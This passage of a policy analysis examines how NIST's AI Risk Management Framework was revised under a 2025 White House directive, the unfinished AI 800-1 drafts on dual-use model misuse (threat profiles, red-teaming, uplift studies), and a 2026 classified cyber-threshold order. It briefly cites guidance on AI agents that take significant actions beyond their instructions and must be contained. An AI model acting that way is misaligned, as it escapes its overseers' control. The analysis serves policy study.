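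The consultation did little to protect the text from later changes. In the second draft, NIST promised a table that would date and describe each change. The table would show deletions, but NIST would not have to record who asked for them or why. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes an eventual revision after users have gained "several years of experience", but NIST made no binding promise to consult again before an earlier change, such as the one the White House ordered in 2025.

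### Who could take part

NIST charged no membership fee for taking part in the consultation and accepted comments by email, so the main requirement was time. Barrett and colleagues sent comments in all four rounds, and their reply to the initial draft ran to 15 pages and had six signatories. The Future of Life Institute had a senior adviser for government affairs to handle its reply. A tenants' group whose members had lost apartments because of a screening algorithm would probably have struggled to put in as much time as either.

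In response, NIST says that it contacted people directly, including nonprofits that represent civil society and consumers, and that it "considered all suggestions". The ACLU applauded NIST's efforts to seek and incorporate feedback, while asking for further improvements. This is encouraging, but the ACLU is a large organization with its own lawyers, so its approval is little evidence of what groups that never wrote in thought of the process.

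NIST also gave the people AI might harm a secondary place in its plans. In the concept paper, it named designers, users and evaluators of AI as its primary audiences, and described those who might be harmed as a fourth audience and "a key motivating factor". Better-placed commenters sometimes spoke up for people who were missing from the drafts. The Berkeley researchers, for example, asked NIST to recognize data workers, the often outsourced staff who label the examples that AI systems learn from.

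## The 2025 directive to revise the AI Risk Management Framework

When NIST published version 1.0 of the AI RMF, it expected to review the text "with formal input from the AI community" by 2028. The White House called for changes before that review. Its AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, two and a half years after version 1.0, told NIST to remove three subjects from the framework: misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI); and climate change.

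In AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the plan in a database of AI laws and policies, the instruction is one sentence under the heading "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values". The Department of Commerce, through NIST, should "eliminate references to" the three subjects. The White House set no deadline and did not define what counts as a reference.

### The revocation of Executive Order 14110

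Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI safety, on October 30, 2023. It gave NIST 270 days to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. NIST released that companion, the Generative AI Profile, on the 270th day. The order also led to AI 800-1, NIST's draft guidance on misuse.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The White House later wrote in the Action Plan that the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". On January 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for an action plan within 180 days. He also told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy.

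Revoking an order cancels a president's instructions, but it doesn't withdraw the documents that agencies wrote while following them. The Profile stayed on NIST's website, though NIST no longer had a presidential instruction to keep it current. In January 2025 NIST still described it as "Developed in part to fulfill" Biden's order. By June 2026 NIST had dropped those words and kept the rest of the description almost unchanged.

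The review of work done under Biden's order did not clearly cover the AI RMF, because NIST had published the framework nine months before that order, under a 2020 statute. The White House therefore had to request any changes to the framework separately. The January orders canceled the old policy and commissioned the plan that contained this request.

### A recommendation that NIST treats as a task

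The plan lists the revision as a "Recommended Policy Action", one of more than 90. A plan of this kind records what the President's staff want agencies to do, but it isn't a statute, a regulation or an executive order. On the day the plan was released, Trump signed three executive orders to carry out other parts of it, but none for the AI RMF. One of the three turned a recommendation about buying "objective" language models into instructions for federal agencies.

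AGORA's "enacted" label for the plan is a database category and has no bearing on the plan's legal force. NIST gave a more telling description in a notice above the online version of the framework (*Executive Summary*), writing that the plan "tasked NIST with several actions". Within the executive branch, a recommendation differs little in practice from a task, because the President could dismiss NIST's director for declining a recommendation, even though declining it would break no law.

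The informality matters more to people outside the government. Objectors would find a recommendation even harder to challenge in court than the edit itself, because it contains no legal finding to dispute and sets no deadline to enforce.

The directive was transparent in one respect, because the White House published it and anyone can see who asked for the change and which subjects it concerns. NIST was less open in 2022, when its staff dropped a passage on catastrophic risk between drafts without telling readers.

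### Counting the references

Because the directive is about references, a word search of the framework gives a first idea of how much of the text it affects. The counts below cover the main text of version 1.0 and its first appendix, which describes the people who work on AI systems, but exclude words inside figures.

| Term | Times | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| "misinformation" or "disinformation" | 0 | Nowhere |
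| "climate" | 0 | Nowhere |
| "diversity, equity, inclusion" | 2 | Govern 3, on an organization's workforce; a list of people who help design AI systems |
| "diversity", including those two | 7 | Mostly the backgrounds of teams |
| "diverse" | 8 | Mostly teams and their perspectives |
| "equity", including the two above | 4 | Also the section on fairness and a passage on balancing social priorities |
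| "sustainability" | 4 | Twice in the summary; Measure 2.12, on environmental impact; a description of senior managers, about the organization's own future |
| "weapon" | 0 | Nowhere |
| "catastrophic" | 1 | Advice on when to stop developing or deploying a system |

NIST could comply with the letter of the directive by changing two phrases in the framework. Two of the directive's three subjects are never mentioned by name, and the third, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), appears twice. In Govern 3, NIST recommends that organizations give priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when they manage AI risk. The other mention includes DEI experts in a long list of people who may help design a system, along with data scientists, product managers and lawyers.

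A broader reading of the directive would cover more of the framework. The framework comes closest to climate change in two passages about computing. In one, NIST mentions the "energy and environmental implications" of heavy computing demands. In the other, Measure 2.12, it asks organizations to assess and document the environmental impact of training and managing models. An editor could keep both because neither mentions the climate, or cut both because they address the same concern. The section on fairness mentions equity, but some version of it has to stay because Congress requires the framework to define fairness and bias.

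The directive orders the removal of words that aren't in the framework, most likely because whoever drafted it was also thinking of the Generative AI Profile, which covers both missing subjects at length. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) summarizes the relevant entries. Under "information integrity", NIST warned that generative AI could make large-scale disinformation and misinformation campaigns easier to run. Under "environmental impacts", it cited an estimate that training a single large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 round-trip flights between San Francisco and New York.

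The Profile's full title begins with the name of the framework, so a reader could reasonably treat it as part of the same work. But the plan names only the framework, and NIST's notice refers to the revision of "AI RMF (1.0)". It is also possible that the drafters listed subjects the administration objects to in general and never searched the text. NIST can change a few phrases if the directive covers only version 1.0, but it might have to remove or rewrite two of the Profile's twelve categories of risk if the directive also covers the Profile.

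### Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

Read literally, the directive does not affect the framework's guidance on catastrophic risk. The framework mentions catastrophic risk explicitly only in its advice on when to stop development and deployment, and that passage contains none of the three subjects. The passages on protecting systems from attack and on being able to shut down a system that behaves unexpectedly do not mention them either.

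A careless edit could still do some damage, because Govern 3 covers two different things. Govern 3.1 recommends that a diverse team inform decisions about risk. Govern 3.2 recommends policies on who oversees an AI system and how people and the system divide the work. Govern 3.2 is unrelated to DEI and is one of the framework's main provisions on human control of AI. If NIST deleted the whole category because of its heading, the advice on oversight would go too. Map 3.5, which recommends that organizations define human oversight "in accordance with organizational policies from the GOVERN function", would then refer to policies that the framework no longer clearly called for.

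Diversity in Govern 3.1 also covers more than race or sex. NIST's examples are "demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise, and backgrounds". If a developer tests whether its model can help someone make a pathogen, its software engineers might see nothing alarming in an answer, while a virologist would recognize the step that amateurs usually get wrong. Govern 3.1 gives the developer a reason to have the virologist on the team. NIST could easily satisfy the White House by removing "demographics" and keeping the other examples, so the danger of losing them comes more from haste than from the directive itself.

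The Profile has separate entries for information that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for models that make cyberattacks easier. Both would remain if NIST removed the material on misinformation and environmental impact.

The administration has also kept NIST working on several related subjects. According to its March 2026 briefing, NIST was coordinating tests of models for dangerous abilities in the cyber, chemical and biological domains, as the plan had called for. The plan also gives NIST work on false content, though under other names. It calls on CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, and on NIST to consider turning its program for evaluating deepfake detection into a formal guideline. The administration objects to federal guidance that treats misinformation as a risk to manage, but apparently not to every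 effort to detect falsehoods.

Another recommendation in the plan could reach further. Under it, OMB would work with all agencies to find and then revise or repeal rules, expressly including guidance documents, that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". Advice to stop developing a dangerous system hinders development, so it would be exempt only if the hindrance were considered necessary. There is no sign that OMB has applied this recommendation to the AI RMF. Still, the framework explicitly mentions catastrophic risk only once, so a future White House could have that mention removed with an instruction as short as the one in 2025.

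### Where the revision stands

In March 2026 NIST listed a revised AI RMF among the products it would write to advance the administration's priorities. In June its main page on the framework stated that version 1.0 "is being revised", and in August the notice on the online version still described the revised text as "in progress". NIST does not appear to have published a draft by early December 2026, more than sixteen months after the directive.

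NIST wouldn't need sixteen months to change two phrases, so it may be preparing a larger revision, or it may not be treating the work as urgent. The March briefing is slight evidence for a larger revision, since it presents the new framework as future work in "high-priority domains", next to a "re-envisioned" version of the consortium through which NIST works with outside organizations on AI. The new version number will be better evidence, because under the rules printed in version 1.0, a minor revision becomes version 1.1 and only a major one changes the first number.

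So far, the directive has changed only the notice above the framework's text. A company that downloads the AI RMF still gets Govern 3 with its original wording. The uncertainty may have had some effect, because companies have less reason to build their policies around a provision that the White House has marked for removal, but that effect would be hard to measure.

NIST responded much faster to a second order about wording. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey's *AI by any other name?* points out that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for the time being. The next day NIST updated its general page on AI, which dates from 2017 and is now titled *Super intelligence*. The page still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name.

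Retitling a web page is far easier than rewriting a framework, so the difference in speed is poor evidence that agencies obey executive orders more readily than recommendations. The new term also means NIST has to decide whether to rename the framework, which matters because state laws cite the framework and the Profile by name. If NIST publishes a "Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework", a court may have to decide whether it is the next version of the same document.

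### Consultation and directed revision

| | Version 1.0, 2021 to 2023 | Revision since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the agenda | Congress required a framework and listed topics; NIST chose the questions | The White House chose subjects to remove |
| Public comment | Four rounds | A general request before the plan; none yet on a revised text |
| Published drafts | A concept paper and two drafts | None by early December 2026 |
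| Reasons for changes | NIST explained some and not others | General reasons for a group of actions; none specific to each deletion |
| Who controls the wording | NIST | NIST, except that the White House has settled part of the outcome |

In February 2025, before writing the plan, the White House asked the public what the plan should contain and received more than 10,000 comments. Andrews's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* described this as extensive public comment from academia, civil society and industry. The request was about AI policy as a whole. Some commenters may have asked for the three deletions, but opponents could not have known to argue against them because the White House had not yet proposed them.

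The comparison is somewhat unfair to NIST, which has not finished and could still publish a draft for comment, as it continues to do for other AI documents. The March briefing invited comments on draft guidelines for automated testing until the end of that month. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that more than 400 people attended a workshop in May on responding to AI incidents. On November 9 NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI systems, with comments due by December 18. Two weeks later, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), CAISI asked for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability a model gives its user.

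The incident workshop is the most useful of these examples because NIST held it in response to the same Action Plan. Evidently, NIST can still consult people when the White House directs its work. It also did so under Biden, whose order assigned the Generative AI Profile and set its deadline. NIST published a draft on April 29, 2024, three months before the final version.

Even so, comments on a revised AI RMF would have less influence than comments on the original. In 2022 the Berkeley researchers could persuade NIST's staff to add a few words on misuse because the staff were free to agree. If a hospital now argued that Measure 2.12 helps it control its electricity costs, the staff might agree and still conclude that the directive leaves them no choice.

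NIST's outside advisory committee also had little opportunity to object. At the end of the March briefing, NIST asked the committee how to engage stakeholders, which other areas of AI interested it, and how to recruit researchers and form partnerships, but did not ask what the revised framework should keep.

### The administration's reasons

In the section of the plan that contains the three deletions, the White House argued that AI should be built "with freedom of speech and expression in mind" and that federal policy should not interfere with that aim. It also wanted the AI that the government buys to reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". It did not give separate reasons for the individual deletions.

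On his first day back in office, Trump had signed an order accusing the Biden administration of using the fight against misinformation as a cover for suppressing lawful speech. From that point of view, a federal document that lists misinformation as a risk encourages companies to restrict what people can say with AI, even if the document is voluntary. This concern has some basis, because voluntary guidance can affect contracts and lawsuits, and people disagree about which statements are misinformation. A cautious company might block a true but disputed claim.

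The order on "woke AI" that Trump signed on the day the plan came out cited an AI model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the American founders, when people asked for pictures of them. The administration blamed this on developers who put DEI ahead of accuracy. The example is real, but it has little to do with Govern 3, which concerns the people who manage risk inside an organization and makes no recommendations about the images a model should generate. A diverse team might have noticed the problem before the product was released.

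In the plan's introduction, the administration rejected "radical climate dogma" as an obstacle to building data centers and power plants quickly. That explains why it would dislike a recommendation to count carbon emissions, but it does not show that the emissions are unimportant or that a company gains nothing by measuring its energy use.

### The objections

Samir Jain, vice president of policy at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told reporters that there was "no reason to weaken the AI Risk Management Framework". He objected to removing references to "some of the real risks that AI poses". This is a fair criticism of an edit to the Profile, which describes misinformation and carbon emissions as risks. It applies less well to version 1.0, where neither term appears in the main text and the two references to DEI concern an organization's staff and advisers.

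Jain also criticized the plan's attempt to regulate the truthfulness of AI systems, arguing that the government should not act as a "Ministry of AI Truth". That phrase points to a tension in the administration's case. The administration objects to officials deciding what counts as misinformation, but the same group of recommendations requires officials to decide whether a language model is objective before the government buys it.

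Industry groups were friendlier to the plan, though the comments Andrews reported did not defend the deletions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised the plan's approach to state laws and permits. The Business Software Alliance welcomed the decision to keep NIST and CAISI involved in setting standards. Companies that sell AI in several countries have a reason to want a stable framework, but they could accept losing Govern 3 much more easily than losing NIST.

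### Choosing values and removing findings

The best defense of the directive is that the AI RMF contains value judgments, and if someone has to make them for a federal document, an elected president has a stronger claim to do so than a laboratory's staff. NIST admitted in the text that the framework involves such judgments. It wrote that when two aims conflict, measurement can show what an organization gives up, but the choice depends on "the values at play in the relevant context". This defense doesn't depend on whether the administration is right about DEI or the climate.

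Supporters of the directive can add that the 2023 text was not neutral. The phrase "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" closely follows the title of an executive order on the federal workforce that Biden signed in June 2021, while NIST was preparing its first request for comments on the framework. Nobody is known to have ordered NIST to use the phrase, but it was the administration's vocabulary, and the staff probably picked it up for that reason. On this view, politics had already shaped the framework less visibly under Biden, and the next president can reverse the change Trump made openly.

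This argument works well for Govern 3. Whether the government should urge private companies to prioritize DEI is a political question, and it was an issue in the 2024 election. A president is entitled to have NIST stop recommending it, at least if Congress has not required otherwise. Congress has not done so here, since the statute lists fairness and bias but not workforce diversity.

It works less well when a passage mixes a recommendation with a factual claim. NIST also wrote that diverse teams are more open about their assumptions, which helps them notice problems. That claim may be wrong, but its truth doesn't depend on who wins an election, and researchers could test it by giving the same flawed system to different kinds of teams and counting the flaws they find. The Profile's estimate of 300 flights is also a factual claim. If the figure is out of date or badly calculated, NIST should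 correct it, but a president's energy policy doesn't change how much carbon the training released.

The directive fails to distinguish recommendations from factual findings. The White House told NIST to eliminate "references", which covers both a recommendation to measure emissions and the emissions figure itself. It could have told NIST to stop recommending DEI programs and environmental reports while leaving staff free to describe any effect of AI for which they had good evidence. That would have given the administration nearly everything it asked for on values, and it would have given a NIST biologist a precedent to cite if they later wanted to report an unwelcome result about pathogens.

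## The draft guidance on misuse of dual-use foundation models

The AI RMF mentions catastrophic risk once and gives no method for measuring it. NIST's draft guidance AI 800-1 provides much of such a method for a narrower problem, people deliberately using an AI model to cause serious harm. NIST published two drafts under Biden, less than six months apart, and took comments on each, but it does not appear to have finished the document.

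Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines on testing AI models and managing the risks of the most capable ones. CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, wrote them. Its first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), came out on July 26, 2024, with comments due by September 9, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). Its second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), followed on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order.

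Both drafts use the definition of a dual-use foundation model from Biden's order. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and works in many contexts. It also performs at a high level, or could easily be modified to, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating the discovery of software flaws. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards.

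NIST did not specify how high a "high level" is. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their comments on the first draft, Schuett, Williams and colleagues estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models that met the technical parts of the definition, but thought that few, if any, posed serious risks. The commenters, most of them researchers at GovAI, suggested that NIST might cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a figure from Biden's order. NIST left this threshold out of the second draft.

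### From forecast to release

The second draft has seven objectives. The developer starts before training by studying "proxy models", which are similar models already in use, to forecast what the new model will be able to do. The developer then writes threat profiles, each of which identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, where the model would help, and what harm could follow. For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

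The developer then plans safeguards to match the model's expected abilities and sets aside the time and money to build them. If the plan depends on keeping the model confidential, the developer also has to protect it from theft, including by its own employees. NIST advises developers who learn of an increased risk of theft to adjust or halt development until the risk is under control.

Once the developer has a model to test, it can start with cheap automated tests, which may be enough to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If the results are unclear or worrying, the developer moves on to slower, more realistic tests. Testers should get the best performance they can out of the model, because an attacker would. In joint pilot studies, US and UK government testers found that models did better on DNA and protein tasks when given programming and bioinformatics tools. The developer should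 also have a "red team" try to get around the safeguards as an attacker would.

The developer then estimates the risk that remains and decides whether to release the model. It can add safeguards, limit who gets access, or wait for better evidence. NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety, since users keep finding new ways to improve a released model or defeat its safeguards. After release, the developer watches for misuse, rewards people who report flaws, promises not to sue researchers who test the model in good faith, and publishes regular reports on its methods and results.

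The guidance is voluntary, and NIST tells developers that other practices may work as well. NIST also describes the science as immature, warning that safeguards are often "brittle" and that test results may not carry over to the real world. These limitations are a fair reason for NIST to hesitate to set a specific number.

### Marginal risk

The second draft focuses on marginal risk, the additional or new risk that a model introduces. If an attacker can already find instructions in a textbook or get them from an older model, a new model that repeats them adds little risk. NIST had already told developers in the first draft to compare a model with an attacker's other resources, but in the second it made marginal risk part of the document's scope and returned to it throughout.

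NIST gives a calculation for cyberattacks. If a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time, an attack that took 100 hours now takes 80, so the attacker can carry out 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25 times as many. If attacks of this kind cost their victims $2 billion a year (a hypothetical figure), the cost rises to $2.5 billion, and the marginal risk is the $500 million increase. NIST warns that the real effect could be smaller, because the additional targets may be harder to break into, or larger, because attacks that take less time may attract more attackers.

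For a rare disaster, the developer can calculate the marginal risk by multiplying the damage by the increase in the disaster's probability. If a model raises the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the marginal risk is $100 million a year.

There is a good case for measuring risk this way. Restricting a model burdens honest users, and it achieves little if attackers can use something else. This approach also stops a developer from treating every alarming answer as evidence of danger, when a search engine might have given the same answer.

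NIST includes existing AI models among an attacker's alternatives, which makes it difficult to choose what to compare a new model with. Suppose that 10% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with only the internet, and that four successive models raise the figure to 14%, 18%, 22% and 26%. Each model adds 4 percentage points to the previous figure, so each would stay under a 5-point limit, though together they add 16. Always comparing with a world without AI would prevent this, but it could also lead a developer to withhold a model that adds almost nothing to what attackers already have. The second draft mentions both kinds of comparison and leaves the choice to the developer.

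### A biological example

The second draft's appendix on chemical and biological misuse covers in some detail the case of a company that is about to train a general-purpose model and wants to know whether the model could help someone start an epidemic.

The company begins with an older model and finds that biology students use it to work out why their experiments fail. It expects the new model to be better at this. NIST suggests considering several kinds of attacker, including an organized violent group, a trained scientist, and a lone actor with little expertise. The company concentrates on the lone actor. A trained virologist might succeed without the model, so the model may add less to that threat.

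Next the company considers the obstacles the lone actor faces. The model could help with technical barriers, such as a lack of laboratory skill, but it cannot supply a laboratory. It could also make the project seem more manageable, which might encourage someone who would otherwise have given up. The company may need the government's help with this assessment, because agencies have information about real attackers that companies lack.

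NIST sorts biological and chemical abilities into three groups, according to how much legitimate use they have, and suggests controls for each.

| Group | Abilities | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed dual-use | Reviewing research, planning experiments | Basic identity checks and monitoring |
| High-impact dual-use | Helping with or automating laboratory work; obtaining, making or designing dangerous agents | Proof of institutional affiliation as well, with closer monitoring |
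| Predominantly harmful | Turning an agent into a weapon; evading biosecurity controls | Tight restrictions, strong security and continuous monitoring |

These groups are the closest thing in either draft to a list of dangerous capabilities. They are not thresholds, because NIST does not specify how well a model must perform before the controls apply. For example, laboratory assistance includes both helping a student interpret a failed experiment and guiding a novice through an entire procedure.

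The company plans to limit laboratory help to users with a verified affiliation. It then tests the model with a large set of written questions, has experts judge some longer answers, and finally runs an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. For safety, the participants work with a harmless virus that poses similar technical problems. NIST recommends choosing participants whose expertise matches the attacker's, giving them several attempts, and looking closely at the best performers, because a few very successful novices could be dangerous even if the average result barely improves.

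In the study, the model raises the novices' success rate by 15 percentage points. When the company adds safeguards and repeats the study, the increase falls to 8 points. NIST advises making the sample large enough to "rule out concerning effect sizes" but does not specify what size is concerning.

If the company has decided to tolerate at most 5 points, it delays the release. A rival with the same model and results might tolerate 10 points and release it that week, and both companies could have followed every practice in the draft.

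The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies biological threats, proposed the repeated study. Its *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) asked NIST to recommend that developers measure how well safeguards work, for instance by giving groups in an uplift study versions of a model with different safeguards. It also asked NIST to tie safeguards to levels of risk, which would have brought the draft closer to setting a real threshold.

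The center also worried that the testing itself could be dangerous. The draft notes that organizations "typically find it valuable" to use harmless substitutes for dangerous pathogens. The center thought this too weak and wanted NIST to recommend against tests that involve making dangerous, transmissible agents. A developer that feels pressure to prove its model is dangerous might otherwise make such an agent during testing.

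### Who sets the limit

Both drafts let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, and neither sets a numerical danger threshold. The first draft did recommend that each organization identify a level of misuse risk it considered unacceptable, define a "risk threshold" for each threat profile, and document its thresholds. NIST removed that practice from the second draft and made several other changes that give developers more discretion.

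| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Define a risk threshold for each threat profile | Match safeguards to expected abilities, considering the organization's "risk tolerances" |
| Record of the plan | The thresholds | The criteria for choosing safeguards, and why they are adequate |
| Release, if the risk is too high | Modify, delay or cancel it | Modify or delay it |
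| Development, if no safeguard is enough | Change the plan, or do not develop the model at all | Change the plan, delaying development if necessary |
| Red teams | Rely on independent outside experts | Consider independence among other factors |

The second draft still has a heading about stopping the development of a model that presents significant misuse risk, and it asks developers to record why they judged a release to be within their risk tolerance. But a developer following the first draft would have had a list of thresholds to show outsiders, who could have compared it with another company's list or checked whether the developer had kept to it. A description of criteria is much harder to compare or check.

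Under either draft, a developer can also revise its limit when the expected benefits of a model increase. This is sensible in principle, because a model that helps cure a disease may be worth more risk than one that writes advertisements. But a company that has spent heavily on a model could also use this provision to loosen its limit after the model tests badly.

Politics doesn't explain these changes. Biden's Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, was in office for both drafts, and nobody is known to have ordered NIST to remove the thresholds. NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, listed the new appendices, marginal risk, open models and the AI supply chain as key updates, but didn't mention that the thresholds were gone. NIST had handled the concept paper's passage on catastrophic risk in much the same way in 2022.

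### What the commenters got

NIST received comments on the first draft from more than 70 experts in industry, academia and civil society. Several changes in the second draft match what they asked for, though this does not prove that a particular comment caused a change.

The comments from Schuett and colleagues may help explain what happened to the thresholds. They distinguished capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which are limits on the probability and severity of harm. They argued that risk estimates were still too unreliable for developers to base release decisions on risk thresholds. A developer can measure how many novices complete a task, but it cannot confidently tell whether its model raises the chance of a pandemic by 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. They wanted developers to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and then to compare test results with the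 capability thresholds.

NIST's second draft follows half of this advice. It no longer asks developers to define risk thresholds, but it doesn't ask for capability thresholds instead. It therefore limits developers less than the first draft did, although the commenters wanted a more reliable kind of limit.

They had more success with smaller suggestions. They had suggested physical security for models, more attention to the companies that supply computing power, and closer alignment with the safety commitments that leading developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. All three appear in some form in the second draft. NIST did not adopt their proposal for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting.

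The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) represents nearly 400 companies, according to its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024). In a summary of its comments, SIIA asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where there was no technical guidance on how to carry them out, and objected that the first draft treated all dual-use models alike. NIST's second draft came close to what the industry wanted. It added a note that the state of the science may put some objectives out of full reach, and it let organizations meet the objectives in a manner "they deem appropriate and proportionate".

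The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development, has written that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The alliance has an interest in appearing influential, but NIST did list open models among its key updates. Anyone can download an open model's weights (its trained parameters), and the developer can't then withdraw the model or control its use. Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to withhold the weights of a model more capable than any existing one. NIST was less strict and suggested trying a model out through a controlled service before releasing the weights. Its emphasis on marginal risk also helps open developers whose models add little to what people can already download.

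The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) had argued that developers could not manage misuse alone. In response, NIST added a section on cloud companies, app stores, outside evaluators and other organizations in the supply chain. CDT's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* called the second draft a "marked improvement". CDT still wanted NIST to encourage developers to use independent experts throughout, including social scientists who understand how criminals behave. It also asked for stronger advice on privacy, since a company looking for misuse could end up reading its users' most sensitive conversations.

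NIST did not adopt some requests. The GovAI researchers and the Johns Hopkins center asked for guidance on specialized biological AI models, which could help design new pathogens. NIST left these models out of the second draft; it had asked the public about them separately in October 2024. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked in its comments on the first draft for the objectives to follow a model's life cycle, from training to the aftermath of an incident. NIST kept its seven objectives and added a diagram showing where they fall in that life cycle.

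In response to the comments, NIST added long appendices on measurement, which made the guidance more detailed and more useful to people who run tests. It also loosened its advice on what to do with the results. Industry had reason to welcome both changes, but the researchers who asked for capability thresholds did not get them.

### What became of the drafts

The Trump administration kept the consultation on AI 800-1 open after it revoked Biden's order. NIST updated its announcement on February 4, 2025, and continued to invite comments until March 15. As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a final version or announced a withdrawal, and its announcement of the second draft carries no withdrawal notice.

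The rest of the series went ahead. At its March 2026 briefing, NIST described AI 800-2, a draft on making automated tests of AI valid and reproducible, and listed AI 800-3, on statistical models for evaluating AI, and AI 800-4, on monitoring AI after release. It promised further guidelines on securing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and on preventing rivals from copying a model by training on its answers. NIST did not mention AI 800-1 at the briefing.

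These documents continue the parts of AI 800-1 about measurement and monitoring, as does CAISI's November 2026 draft on measuring uplift, which covers the kind of study described in the biological example. They leave out the part where a developer decides how much danger is acceptable and what to do if a model exceeds it. Under Trump's June 2026 order, a classified process sets the threshold for cyber abilities.

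The administration is still willing to have NIST advise companies on dangerous AI. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents exceed their instructions. The practices include shutting down the undesired activity, notifying the government, and strengthening containment before letting the agents resume work.

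That guidance covers agents that take significant actions nobody told them to take, and it excludes cases where an attacker gave the instructions. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI that escapes human control, noted the need for future guidance on accidents and misaligned models. Two years later, NIST had helped write some such guidance for agents, while its guidance on misuse was still a draft.

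The silence on AI 800-1 could have several causes. The draft takes its definition of a dual-use model from an order that has since been revoked, so finishing the draft would require some rewriting. CAISI got a new name and new priorities in 2025. Models also improved so quickly that a text from January 2025 may have seemed out of date. NIST has given no public explanation, so it isn't possible to tell whether the silence reflects a political decision or ordinary neglect.

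NIST published the final version of the Generative AI Profile, which came from the same executive order, on the same day as the first draft of AI 800-1. The Profile outlasted the order and still has legal effect under Texas law. Someone would have to withdraw or edit it to get rid of it, and others would notice. A few more months of work under the previous administration would have put AI 800-1 in the same position. Because it was still a draft, it could be abandoned without an order, a public notice or a reason.

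This is an easier way to drop guidance than the public instruction the White House used for the AI RMF, because opponents of dropping AI 800-1 have no announced decision to object to and can't be sure that anyone made one.

### What an unfinished draft can still do

A draft has even less legal effect than finished guidance, which records the agency's settled view. NIST released AI 800-1 for comment, so a court would have little reason to treat it as an official standard. A company would also struggle to persuade a Texas court that a draft NIST never completed is a "nationally or internationally recognized" framework.

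The draft could still be useful evidence in a negligence case. Suppose a developer releases a model without testing whether it helps novices with dangerous biology, and someone uses it in an attack. A lawyer for the victims could show that NIST had described such tests in detail in January 2025, which would make it hard for the developer to argue that nobody had thought of them. The developer could reply that NIST never adopted the draft and had called the methods immature. A judge might let the jury see the draft but would probably give it less weight than the finished AI RMF.

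Developers now use many of the safeguards in AI 800-1. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026, describes five current practices, all of which appear in NIST's drafts: removing dangerous material from training data, training models further to make them safer, monitoring their use, controlling access, and testing before release.

The companies may not have taken these practices from NIST. NIST's first draft cited the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a smaller developer, Magic, so NIST clearly borrowed some of the practices from developers. Many developers had also promised in Seoul to publish safety policies by February 2025, which gave them a reason to write these practices down whether or not NIST finished its guidance.

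The drafts' influence on legislation is just as uncertain. California requires large developers to make disclosures about risk thresholds, and these resemble the documentation in NIST's first draft more than anything in the second. But the resemblance alone doesn't show that California's legislators used either draft.

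## The 2026 order that moved frontier-model thresholds to a classified process

AI 800-1 left each developer to decide how much danger to tolerate from its own model. On June 2, 2026, Donald Trump signed an order under which the government sets a threshold for one danger, a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. He gave the final decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. NIST only advises, and the public cannot see the tests or the threshold.

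### What the order sets up

The process that led to the order began in April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In the Federal Register text of Executive Order 14409, Trump promises not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" but adds that advanced AI raises "new national security considerations". Much of the order concerns the defense of computer networks, but Section 3 covers frontier models.

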